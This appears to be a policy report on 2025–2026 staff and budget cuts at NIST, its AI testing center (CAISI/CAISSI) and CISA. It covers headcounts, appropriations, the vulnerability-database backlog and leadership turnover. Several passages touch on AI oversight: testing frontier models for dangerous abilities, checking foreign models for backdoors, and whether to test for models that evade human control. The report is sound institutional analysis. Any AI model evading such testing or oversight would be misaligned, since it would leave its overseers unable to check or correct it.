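Cybersecurity Dive reported that Matthew Scholl, who had joined NIST in 2004 and headed its Computer Security Division, left in the spring of 2025. Two of the division's group leaders and about ten other colleagues left in the same round. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security policy official, said the division had pushed the government to prepare for quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption, "when no one else was paying attention." He feared the issue would now need new advocates.

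However, the cryptography team lost only one member. A person familiar with the team called it "very solid" and said it was already working on the next set of algorithms with many outside collaborators.

### Who left

In February 2025 the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, according to Lawfare (2025). The Commerce Department fired only 73, on March 3, according to Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025). Of these, 42 had joined under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing and let NIST recruit experts in critical technologies. Axios (2025) reported that none of the 73 were technical staff.

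Most people left by routes other than dismissal. In *NIST Budget Update*, Szakal (2025) reported that NIST had about 420 fewer employees by May because of deferred resignation, early retirement, buyouts and the loss of probationary staff. Zhang found that only about 80 of the 700 or more people who left during the year had taken deferred resignation, and that NIST had completed no layoffs. Subtracting those 80 and the 73 dismissals from the 420 leaves roughly 270 people, most of whom probably took early retirement or a buyout. Early retirement is open only to long-serving employees, so it tends to remove the specialists who are hardest to replace.

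Published figures for NIST's net staff loss differ. Zhang's original article, based on OPM data, gives 17 percent for NIST and 15 percent for the Energy Department, but the American Physical Society's reprint reverses the two figures. The original is probably right, because its publisher updated it more than two weeks after the reprint appeared and kept the 17 percent figure for NIST. By either figure, NIST shrank much faster than the government as a whole.

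The Information Technology Laboratory, which does NIST's cybersecurity work and much of its AI measurement, fared worse. Its director, Kevin Stine, told an advisory board in early 2026 that it had lost about 89 people and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). That is a loss of about 24 percent if the laboratory hired almost nobody. The laboratory's Computer Security Division had 95 federal employees in February 2025 and lost more than a fifth of them within a few months. The March firings may have spared technical staff, but technical staff did leave through the voluntary programs.

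### Requested and enacted budgets

Congress funded NIST for fiscal year 2025 through a continuing resolution, which kept laboratory research funding at its 2024 level. The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) and the version they presented three months earlier.

| | 2025 enacted | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
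|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Buildings and repairs | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| **Total without earmarks** | **1,157.0** | **832.0** | **1,183.9** | **854.0** | **1,025.2** |
| Earmarks | 0 | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |

For 2026 the administration proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million, or 28 percent. The proposal would take $150 million from laboratory research and end the $175 million Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps smaller manufacturers adopt new technology. NIST (2025) requested no increase for any program, including AI.

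Congress refused, and the Senate Appropriations Committee announced that the final bill gave NIST $1.847 billion, including $1.25 billion for research. Both figures overstate NIST's own resources because they include earmarks, which are funds that Congress directs to particular outside projects. Without earmarks, funding for laboratory research fell by $13.3 million, or 1.5 percent. The earmarks in the research account include nothing for administration, so NIST has to manage hundreds of millions of dollars in outside grants without extra money for staff, according to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes, March 27, 2026* (2026).

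APS News (2026) calculated that the 2027 request would again cut NIST by 28 percent, not counting earmarks. The House Appropriations Committee approved its own bill by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The committee kept the manufacturing program but gave the laboratories slightly less than the president had requested. As of mid-June, Congress had not settled the final amounts.

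Lawmakers also set a minimum for AI in 2026. The explanatory statement that accompanied the bill, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directed NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on it, of which the AI testing center was to get up to $10 million. NIST's budget submission shows how this fits with its other research:

| Area | 2025 budget ($ million) | 2026 budget ($ million) | 2027 request ($ million) | Positions in 2025, 2026 and 2027 |
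|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 | 81, 93, 127 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 88.0 | 88.0 | 85.0 | 216, 199, 199 |
| Quantum technology | 62.0 | 90.0 | 62.0 | 141, 130, 130 |
| Biotechnology | 41.1 | 57.4 | 38.0 | 163, 150, 150 |
| Fundamental and applied metrology | 309.9 | 253.1 | 204.5 | 982, 886, 886 |

NIST's other research depends on metrology, the science of measurement. The metrology budget fell by $57 million in 2026, while quantum technology and biotechnology together gained $44 million. If Congress grants the 2027 request, metrology will have lost a third of its funding in two years.

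NIST committed only $38.2 million of the $51 million it had for AI in 2025, so a shortage of money does not explain any slowdown in its AI work that year. It employed the equivalent of 67 full-time staff in 81 positions. The hiring freeze probably accounts for part of the gap. Slow approvals may also hold up spending. In late March 2026, about two months after Congress settled the year's budget, NIST was still waiting for the executive branch to approve its spending plan.

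The 2027 request would cut most research areas by reducing spending on contracts, grants, supplies and equipment, without abolishing positions. NIST managers told the advisory committee in March that they would not force anyone out, but would let staff numbers fall through attrition and hire more slowly outside priority areas. If attrition is as uneven as it was in 2025, NIST could still lose people from the areas it wants to protect.

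### The dispute over priorities

The administration wants NIST to concentrate on AI, quantum technology, biotechnology, communications and cybersecurity, and to carry out its other legal duties as cheaply as possible. MeriTalk reported that the administration justified the 2026 cuts partly by saying NIST had funded awards for curricula that "advance a radical climate agenda." NIST's new strategy puts more emphasis on helping American companies shape international standards and bring inventions to market. In June 2025, officials described plans for an AI center that would work with industry and show results within three to four years, according to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes, June 10-11, 2025* (2025).

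This approach has some merit, because an institute that has lost a sixth of its staff cannot keep doing everything. Stine said the constraints had forced "a very focused discussion" about what mattered most. But the 2027 request does not match the stated priorities very well. It would return quantum funding to its 2025 level and cut biotechnology funding below its 2025 level. AI is the only research area that would get an increase, all of it for the AI testing center. Funding for the rest of NIST's AI work would stay at about $46 million.

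Critics of the cuts include groups that share the administration's aim of beating China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish national security think tank, argued in *Cutting NIST's Workforce Threatens American Tech Innovation and Leadership* (2025) that losing researchers would help America's rivals. In *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*, the mechanical engineers' society ASME called the 2026 budgets for NIST and other science agencies a "significant win".

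In April 2026 a coalition that included Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and a software industry association asked House appropriators to increase NIST's AI funding. In their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they supported the administration's AI Action Plan and based their case on NIST's expertise in measurement science, the field in which the administration had just proposed the largest research cut.

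### AI guidance, drafts and testing

NIST's best-known AI publication is its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. Many companies base software design decisions on it. Staff losses in 2025 could delay updates to the framework, and guides to AI become outdated quickly. NIST officials described their AI work in some detail at the March 2026 meeting, but the minutes record no revision of the framework.

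The minutes list much other AI work in progress. NIST was developing security standards for AI data centers, guidelines to help courts identify deepfakes, and advice on preventing hijacking of AI systems and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. More than 1,700 people had registered for a webinar on international AI standards. NIST was therefore still working on AI guidance, but the minutes do not show how many projects were late or how many more a larger staff could have taken on.

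NIST is also trying to speed up the early stages of standard-setting with a pilot project in which it writes "zero drafts", preliminary texts that a formal standards committee can use as a starting point. This could save a committee months of work. The project does less to solve NIST's staffing problem, because someone still has to understand the research behind the draft and defend it while the committee rewrites it.

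On July 27, 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a platform for comparing AI models. Developers can volunteer their models, which NIST grades on private data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Privacy matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well by repeating memorized answers.

*NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes the first of the platform's four phases as three image analysis tasks, one each in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST would accept very few other tests or models at first, while it worked out how to collaborate with outside partners. The launch shows that NIST could still start a new AI program after the departures. Results from the later phases will be needed to show whether it has the staff to run one on a large scale.

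### Backlogs in encryption and vulnerability work

NIST and its Canadian counterpart check that commercial encryption products meet government standards before agencies rely on them. The backlog was nearly two years in 2020. NIST had reduced it to about six months by early 2026, although the 30 most recently completed reviews had taken an average of 348 days.

The program's manager, David Hawes, told the advisory board that this progress came "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would be much shorter without that loss. The reviews involve reading hundreds of pages of technical documents, a job that NIST used to give to junior employees and is now trying to automate in part. Hawes's statement is the most direct evidence that the departures slowed NIST's work, though he did not estimate by how much. Agencies need the reviews soon because NIST plans to deprecate older forms of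 encryption by 2030, and agencies have to replace them with forms that can resist quantum computers.

The best-known backlog is in the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of security flaws in software. When someone reports a flaw, NIST's analysts "enrich" its entry by adding details such as its severity and the products it affects. Security teams use this information to decide which flaws to fix first.

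The problems with NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) began almost a year before the staff cuts, when the contract for enriching its entries lapsed in February 2024, Otto reports in *Federal audit reveals NIST's NVD is plagued by poor planning and duplication*. The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective* puts the backlog at 13,000 entries that month and more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. By November 2024, NIST was publishing updates on its efforts to clear the backlog.

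NIST enriched nearly 42,000 vulnerability entries in 2025 and said it was working faster than ever, according to The Record (2026). At that rate, clearing the backlog would have taken about eight months with no new reports, and reports in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

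That month NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry and began choosing which ones to enrich by risk. It moved backlogged entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". It may still return to some of them, and it has always given priority to flaws that attackers are known to be using, according to VPN Central's *NIST shifts NVD to a risk-based model as CVE volume keeps climbing*. Because of the new category, a smaller official backlog after April 2026 would not necessarily mean that NIST had caught up.

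The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) concluded in May that NIST had not done enough to clear the backlog or keep pace with new reports. The inspector general also faulted management for poor planning, duplication with other federal programs and failure to communicate with users. *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026), by the technology think tank ITIF, called for better coordination between agencies and more modern infrastructure.

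CSO Online's *US government report slams NIST for NVD backlog* (2026) reports that NIST's defenders blamed budget cuts for the backlog in the National Vulnerability Database, and adds that generative AI had changed how people find and fix flaws. The budget explanation is weak for 2025 and 2026, when NIST's cybersecurity funding stayed at $88 million. Staffing is a more plausible contributor, since the division that runs the database lost more than a fifth of its employees. But the backlog was already growing before they left, and NIST can enrich more entries than ever and still fall behind if reports of new flaws rise faster.

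## Staff and budget records of the federal AI testing center

NIST's AI testing center examines frontier models for dangerous abilities and security flaws. It opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Congress kept its funding at about $10 million a year through both changes of administration policy, so its troubles did not come from budget cuts. In 2025 it lost its first director and part of its mission. In 2026 it went through two more directors in about three months, and the White House began to supervise it more closely.

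### The AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration announced the institute on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy, became its first director the following February. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that he still held the post in July 2026 and that many people consider the center's technical staff among the best in Washington.

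The institute had no legal power to inspect a model or delay its release, so it needed AI companies' cooperation. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It could test a model and suggest changes, but the company was free to ignore them. CAISI later made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

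Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes a lot of skilled work. IFP, a think tank that wants a larger center, points out that a model's performance depends partly on the software around it, so testers have to try different setups to find out what it can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning, since it may have reached a right answer by brute-force guessing, or a wrong one because the question was badly written. For tests involving chemical or biological weapons, the center would probably need help from specialists at the Energy Department or Homeland Security.

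### Departures and a new name in 2025

Kelly left in early February 2025, soon after Trump took office. A few days later, Vice President Vance led the American delegation to an international AI summit in Paris without any of the institute's technical staff.

The institute was only 15 months old, so many of its specialists were probably still probationary employees. NIST spared technical staff when it fired probationary employees, so these specialists were probably not fired then, though some may have left through the voluntary programs.

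In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a new mission. The advocacy group ARI, which lobbies for the center's funding, welcomed the change. Its president, Brad Carson, called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

### The old and new missions

The institute published a strategy in May 2024 with three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices, and support institutions and cooperation around AI safety. The current mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, lists six tasks, which are essentially the ones Lutnick set in 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI". The table compares these tasks with the institute's strategy and its other announcements from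 2023 and 2024.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute | CAISI and CAISSI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to study | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | Narrower |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
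| Guidance | Guidelines on safety | Guidelines on security, and help with voluntary industry standards | Partly kept |
| AI-generated content | Standards for identifying it | No mention | Dropped |
| Work with other agencies | Joint testing for national security risks | Joint testing, including with intelligence agencies | Kept |
| Foreign models | Not a separate goal | Check them for backdoors and foreign influence, and track how widely other countries' systems are used | Added |
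| Other governments | Cooperate with their safety institutes on testing | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology | Largely reversed |
| AI companies | Partners in testing | The center is their main contact in government | Added |

Most of the center's practical work on national security continued. Two people familiar with it told Transformer in July 2026 that the center was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden. Carson's description is therefore fair if the core mission was to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

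It is less fair if the core mission was safety in the wider sense. The institute could study a model that treated job applicants unfairly, because that affects individual rights. The new statement gives CAISI no clear reason to do so. The statement also leaves unclear whether the center should test for models that evade human control, since it lists cybersecurity and weapons only as examples of the risks to cover.

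The new mission also gives the center more to do for the companies it evaluates. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for CAISI: wider use of AI in the US economy, international conditions that favor American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. A center that promotes American models abroad might be reluctant to publicize their flaws. The institute had a milder version of this problem because it needed the companies' goodwill to get access to their models.

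### How many people work there

The center's headcount is hard to establish because NIST's budget tables combine it with that of other AI research. The combined total was 81 positions in 2025 and 93 in 2026, so the center must have had fewer.

The center's budget allows a rough estimate of its staff size. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee, including benefits and overhead, at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and $15 million for 43. The actual number could be higher because NIST pays less than IFP assumes, or lower because the center also has to pay for computing. Transformer reports that the center's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has more than three times as many staff. These estimates are too imprecise to show how many people left the center in early 2025.

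Pay makes it harder for the center to grow. The administration's 2027 budget request includes 34 new positions, for which NIST lists salaries of $169,279 for the ten most senior and $143,913 for most of the others. IFP used $195,200 as a typical salary for technical staff and thinks senior researchers would need more. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that testing experts could easily earn more at a company. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wants the center to recruit talented people for "tours of duty," much as the Digital Service did.

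### Why its budget is either $10 million or $15 million

Published figures for the center's budget differ. The Associated Press reported $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, in a story ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP and Transformer both put it at about $15 million.

The center received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. A $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund that mostly finances upgrades to agencies' IT systems, added $5 million a year in 2025 and 2026. IFP notes that the loan predates CAISI and had a narrower purpose, which was to develop ways of testing models and help agencies adopt AI securely, but it includes the money because the work overlaps with what the center does now.

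Both figures are right for 2026, but $10 million better reflects what the center can count on. Congress approved "up to" that amount, and the two years that the loan covered ended on September 30.

Both reported ratios of British to American funding imply that the British institute has a budget of between $80 million and $90 million. Transformer uses the $15 million figure for the center and reports that the British institute has almost six times as much. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of total government spending that Britain gives its institute. That comparison exaggerates the practical gap, because testing a model costs roughly the same whatever the size of the country. The absolute gap matters more, since the two institutes often examine the same American models.

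### Proposals for more money

Several proposals would give the center more money, but Congress had adopted none of them by mid-November 2026.

| Proposal | Yearly amount | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | $20 million, 2027 to 2032 | House Science Committee approved it in June 2026 |
| Administration's 2027 request | $27 million | Congress still working on 2027 spending |
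| IFP's estimate for a basic center | $26 million | Think tank proposal |
| IFP's estimate for all its assigned tasks | $84 million | Think tank proposal |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Discussion draft, not introduced as of July 2026 |

The administration's request is the most likely to produce money soon, because it is part of the annual spending process. It would add $16 million to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. Of the increase, $11 million would go to rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million to research and published evaluations aimed at "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values." Only about $5 million of the $16 million would go to pay and benefits, and most of the rest would go to contracts, equipment and communications. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing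 for the July hearing, also gives the total as $27 million. Gates and Szakal gave it as $28 million in June, probably because they counted an adjustment of about $1 million twice.

With the extra money, NIST would aim to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029, compared with four and then five without it. The administration sent Congress these targets in April 2026, about two months before it stopped the center from publishing its assessments.

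IFP estimated the center's costs by listing the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan, consulting people at AI testing organizations, and comparing staff levels at similar institutes. Its higher figure includes $24.6 million to develop tests and standards and $13.7 million to run the tests and monitor the field. That figure is close to the British institute's budget, which is a useful but not independent check because IFP used that institute as a model. Even IFP's basic center would cost nearly as much as the administration has requested.

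The spending bills for 2027 were late. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a committee draft on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year.

The administration could find money for the center without waiting for Congress, though it would have to take that money from something else. IFP estimates that NIST can redirect about 70 percent of its main research account, and the Commerce Department has a fund for one-time expenses that is typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year.

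### Bills to put the center into law

No law requires the government to have an AI testing center, just as none required it to have 18F, so this administration or a later one could abolish the center without asking Congress.

H.R. 9363, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would fix this and rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill authorizes spending of $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

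Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much the center would need. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Transformer's sources said the committee settled on $20 million because House rules prevented it from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriators. Both explanations can be true. Members of both parties supported a higher figure, including the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. In July Obernolte told Kratsios that the right number was probably closer to $100 million, and Kratsios agreed that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources."

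The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2 discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is more ambitious. It would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and the center would license private organizations to audit frontier models. Developers would have to have a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats found this provision too broad, and Transformer judged in July that it had all but ended the bill's chances in this Congress.

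H.R. 9363 would take the smaller step of ordering a study of whether the center should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments, because the Commerce Department's job is to promote business, which could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience in national security. Moving the center would also have drawbacks, such as separating its testers from NIST's measurement scientists. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

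### Three leaders in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. The White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, according to Transformer. Burns would have brought recent experience at a frontier company, which the government finds hard to recruit, but he would also have been testing his former employer's models.

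His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and later worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Arvind Raman, whom the Senate had confirmed as NIST's director in May, became the center's acting director as well. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not by November 8.

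During Fall's short tenure, the Commerce Department had by mid-June imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fall's office appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and he was briefed on its technical capabilities. But Transformer found that the outcome depended mostly on a contest among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, who had no direct role in AI testing. Fall did hold technical meetings with Anthropic, but Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access to the models.

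The testing center's name changed again in the autumn, and it was using CAISSI by October 12. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and by September 30 NIST had retitled its general AI web page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that he announced the force in early October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. He also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar.

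On that day The Information, a technology news site, reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. If both accounts are correct, either the two men did not accept the offer or sharing control did not solve the coordination problems.

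The Associated Press reported a somewhat looser arrangement on November 8. Two former government officials said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Neither report confirms that the three officials have moved. Formally, the center is still part of NIST, and Raman is still its acting director.

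### Why the losses in 2025 and 2026 differ

In 2025 Kelly left the center, and it lost the public safety and individual rights parts of its mission and its role in building an international network of safety institutes. These losses resulted from the election of a president who wanted less AI regulation and more attention to competition with China. The workforce cuts may have caused some additional departures, but the center's funding held steady.

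By 2026 most of the cuts were over. The center lost Burns and then Fall, and later it lost the freedom to publish its assessments. Some of its senior officials may now report to the White House. The cause of Fall's resignation is unclear, but the other changes came from the administration's decisions about the center specifically. More staff or a bigger budget would not have prevented them, although a bigger budget might have made the center's advice harder to ignore.

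### Influence and independence

Supporters of closer ties to the White House hope these ties will bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The dispute over Mythos and Fable gives some support to the hope for prominence, because the center had tested the model but people elsewhere made the decisions. Staff who work alongside Kratsios and Cairncross could at least explain the results before a decision.

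Britain's institute shows that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still do respected work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their 2026 models and CAISI with none. But the institute also has far more staff and money than CAISI, so its influence may come more from the quality of its findings than from Leung's advisory role.

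There is little sign yet that White House attention has led to more funding. The administration requested $27 million in the same month it removed Burns, well before it planned to move the three officials. Kratsios has publicly supported more funding. The administration could provide it before Congress passes a budget by redirecting money within NIST or the Commerce Department.

Critics worry that officials might change or suppress findings that would embarrass the president or the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI result. But the risk is greater when the center does not publish its findings, because outsiders cannot compare them with what the White House says about them.

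The center was never legally independent, and the White House removed Burns and stopped the reports while the center was still fully under the Commerce Department. Moving three officials would therefore add less political control than critics suggest. It could still affect everyday work, because a tester who reported to the White House would send unwelcome results to someone who may already have promised a company or the president a particular outcome, rather than to a NIST manager whose career depends on accurate measurement.

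H.R. 9363 would make the center harder to abolish and give its staff more job stability, but setting out the center's duties in law would not necessarily stop a president from dismissing its director. A requirement to publish results by a fixed deadline, with exceptions for classified material, would address the fear of suppressed findings more directly. It would also matter to the companies, which Trump asked in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. As of November, his administration had not explained how it would check their compliance.

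## Staff and budget records of the cyber defense agency CISA

CISA, the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps defend computer networks, lost about a third of its staff between January 2025 and March 2026, while AI was making software flaws easier to find and exploit. Congress limited how much CISA's budget was cut, and the administration began rehiring in 2026.

### What CISA's staff do

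CISA's threat hunters search federal networks for intruders, and its incident responders help remove them. Its analysts monitor agencies' computers with software that detects suspicious activity almost as it happens. They also keep a public catalog of flaws that attackers are exploiting. If a flaw is dangerous enough, CISA issues an emergency directive that civilian agencies must follow. CISA (2026) told a House committee that it had issued three of these directives in 2025.

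Outside the federal government, CISA mostly works by persuasion. Its advisers in ten regions help local governments, hospitals and utilities, many of which have few IT staff. Its penetration testers try to break into organizations' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. CISA also publishes advice on building and using AI securely, including guidelines for developers that it wrote with its British counterpart in 2023.

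Some of this work depends on a few people whom outsiders trust. CISA's ransomware warning program, for example, acts on tips that criminals have entered a network. Staff must identify the network's owner and warn them before the criminals lock the files. David Stern, the driving force behind the program, has left the agency, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026).

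### How many people left

Published headcounts for 2025 seem to conflict. An employee quoted in Geller's *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (2025) said in early June that CISA had lost about 1,000 people and had around 2,200 left. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) reports that OPM still counted 3,178 at the end of September. OPM's count probably included hundreds of people on paid leave.

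Later figures are closer together. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers probe CISA leader over staffing decisions* (2026) reports on a chart that Representative Bennie Thompson, a Mississippi Democrat, entered into the record of a January hearing. Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, gave similar numbers, and he gave an updated total the next month in *Oversight Hearing* (2026).

| Date | Employees | Source |
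|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 3,395 | Congressional Research Service, from OPM data |
| Before January 20, 2025 | 3,387 | CyberScoop |
| Early June 2025 | About 2,200 | Geller |
| September 2025 | 3,178 | Congressional Research Service, from OPM data |
| Mid-December 2025 | 2,389 | CyberScoop |
| February 2026 | 2,341 | Gottumukkala |
| March 2026 | 2,285 | Congressional Research Service, from OPM data |

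CISA had lost 29 percent of its staff by mid-December and 33 percent by the end of March. At the January hearing, Gottumukkala put the previous year's attrition at 7.5 percent, which he said was lower than at most agencies. He may have been using payroll figures like OPM's, which show staff falling 6 percent in the year to September 2025.

Most people left through buyouts and early retirement, though there were also layoffs. Between 600 and 700 took offers that DHS made in the spring of 2025, which leaves 300 to 400 for the earlier rounds. These figures exclude contractors, many of whom stopped working for CISA when it abruptly canceled their contracts. *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) cited a source who said the agency planned to cut its full-time staff by about half and its contractors by 40 percent, but CISA lost well under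 half of its employees.

The best figures by division come from the administration's 2026 budget request, reported by Federal News Network (2025). They count CISA's funded positions, including vacant ones, so they show the cuts the administration proposed rather than how many employees left.

| Division | Positions in 2025 | 2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,267 | 1,063 | −16% |
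| Integrated operations | 827 | 500 | −40% |
| Mission support | 788 | 570 | −28% |
| Infrastructure security | 343 | 325 | −5% |
| Stakeholder engagement | 200 | 53 | −74% |
| Risk management | 179 | 58 | −68% |
| Emergency communications | 104 | 80 | −23% |
| **Whole agency** | **3,732** | **2,649** | **−29%** |

About two-thirds of the cut to integrated operations came from ending a 224-position chemical safety inspection program that had lost its legal authority in 2023. Defense One described the same budget request as a cut from 3,292 employees to 2,324. Those numbers are lower, apparently because they are full-time equivalents instead of positions.

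### Vacancies and transfers

In a November 2025 memo obtained by Cybersecurity Dive, Gottumukkala told staff that the cuts had "limited CISA's ability to fully support national security imperatives" and put the vacancy rate at about 40 percent "across key mission areas". State coordinators and regional advisers were among the hardest hit. Two months later he told Congress, "we have the staff that we need," according to Cybersecurity Dive. The memo is better evidence of what he thought, because he wrote it for employees who knew which jobs were vacant.

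His successor, Nick Andersen, was more open about the shortage, telling Congress in March 2026 that CISA had 1,000 vacancies, according to The Record's *CISA's acting chief warns shutdown is increasing cyber risks, causing resignations*. That is about the difference between the 3,294 full-time equivalents in CISA's 2025 budget and the 2,285 people OPM counted that month. Andersen also said that six members of a highly technical threat hunting and incident response team had resigned on a single day.

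DHS also moved some CISA employees to other parts of the department, 65 of them according to Thompson's chart. In January Gottumukkala denied that any CISA staff had moved to immigration enforcement during his time there, which contradicted published reports. In February he confirmed that DHS had ordered about 70 people to transfer within the department, according to Briefly's *CISA's acting chief says 70 staff were reassigned to other DHS offices*, a repost of a news story. It is unclear how many of them moved to immigration work. The 70 made up about 2 percent of CISA's original staff, but forced transfers can also prompt people to resign.

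### Programs that CISA ended or reduced

In 2025 CISA stopped supporting a center through which election officials shared warnings about cyberattacks. Many state and local election offices were in disarray afterwards, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026). In September 2025, CISA also ended its funding agreement with a sister center that served state and local governments more generally. DHS still offered cybersecurity grants, which can pay for equipment or training but do not give a county early warning of an attack on its neighbor. It offered $91.7 million to state and local governments that year and $12.1 million to tribal governments.

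CISA played a smaller role in the November 2026 midterms. It offered free services such as vulnerability scanning and activated a group to share information about threats, but otherwise largely stayed out of public view, according to *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (Matishak, 2026).

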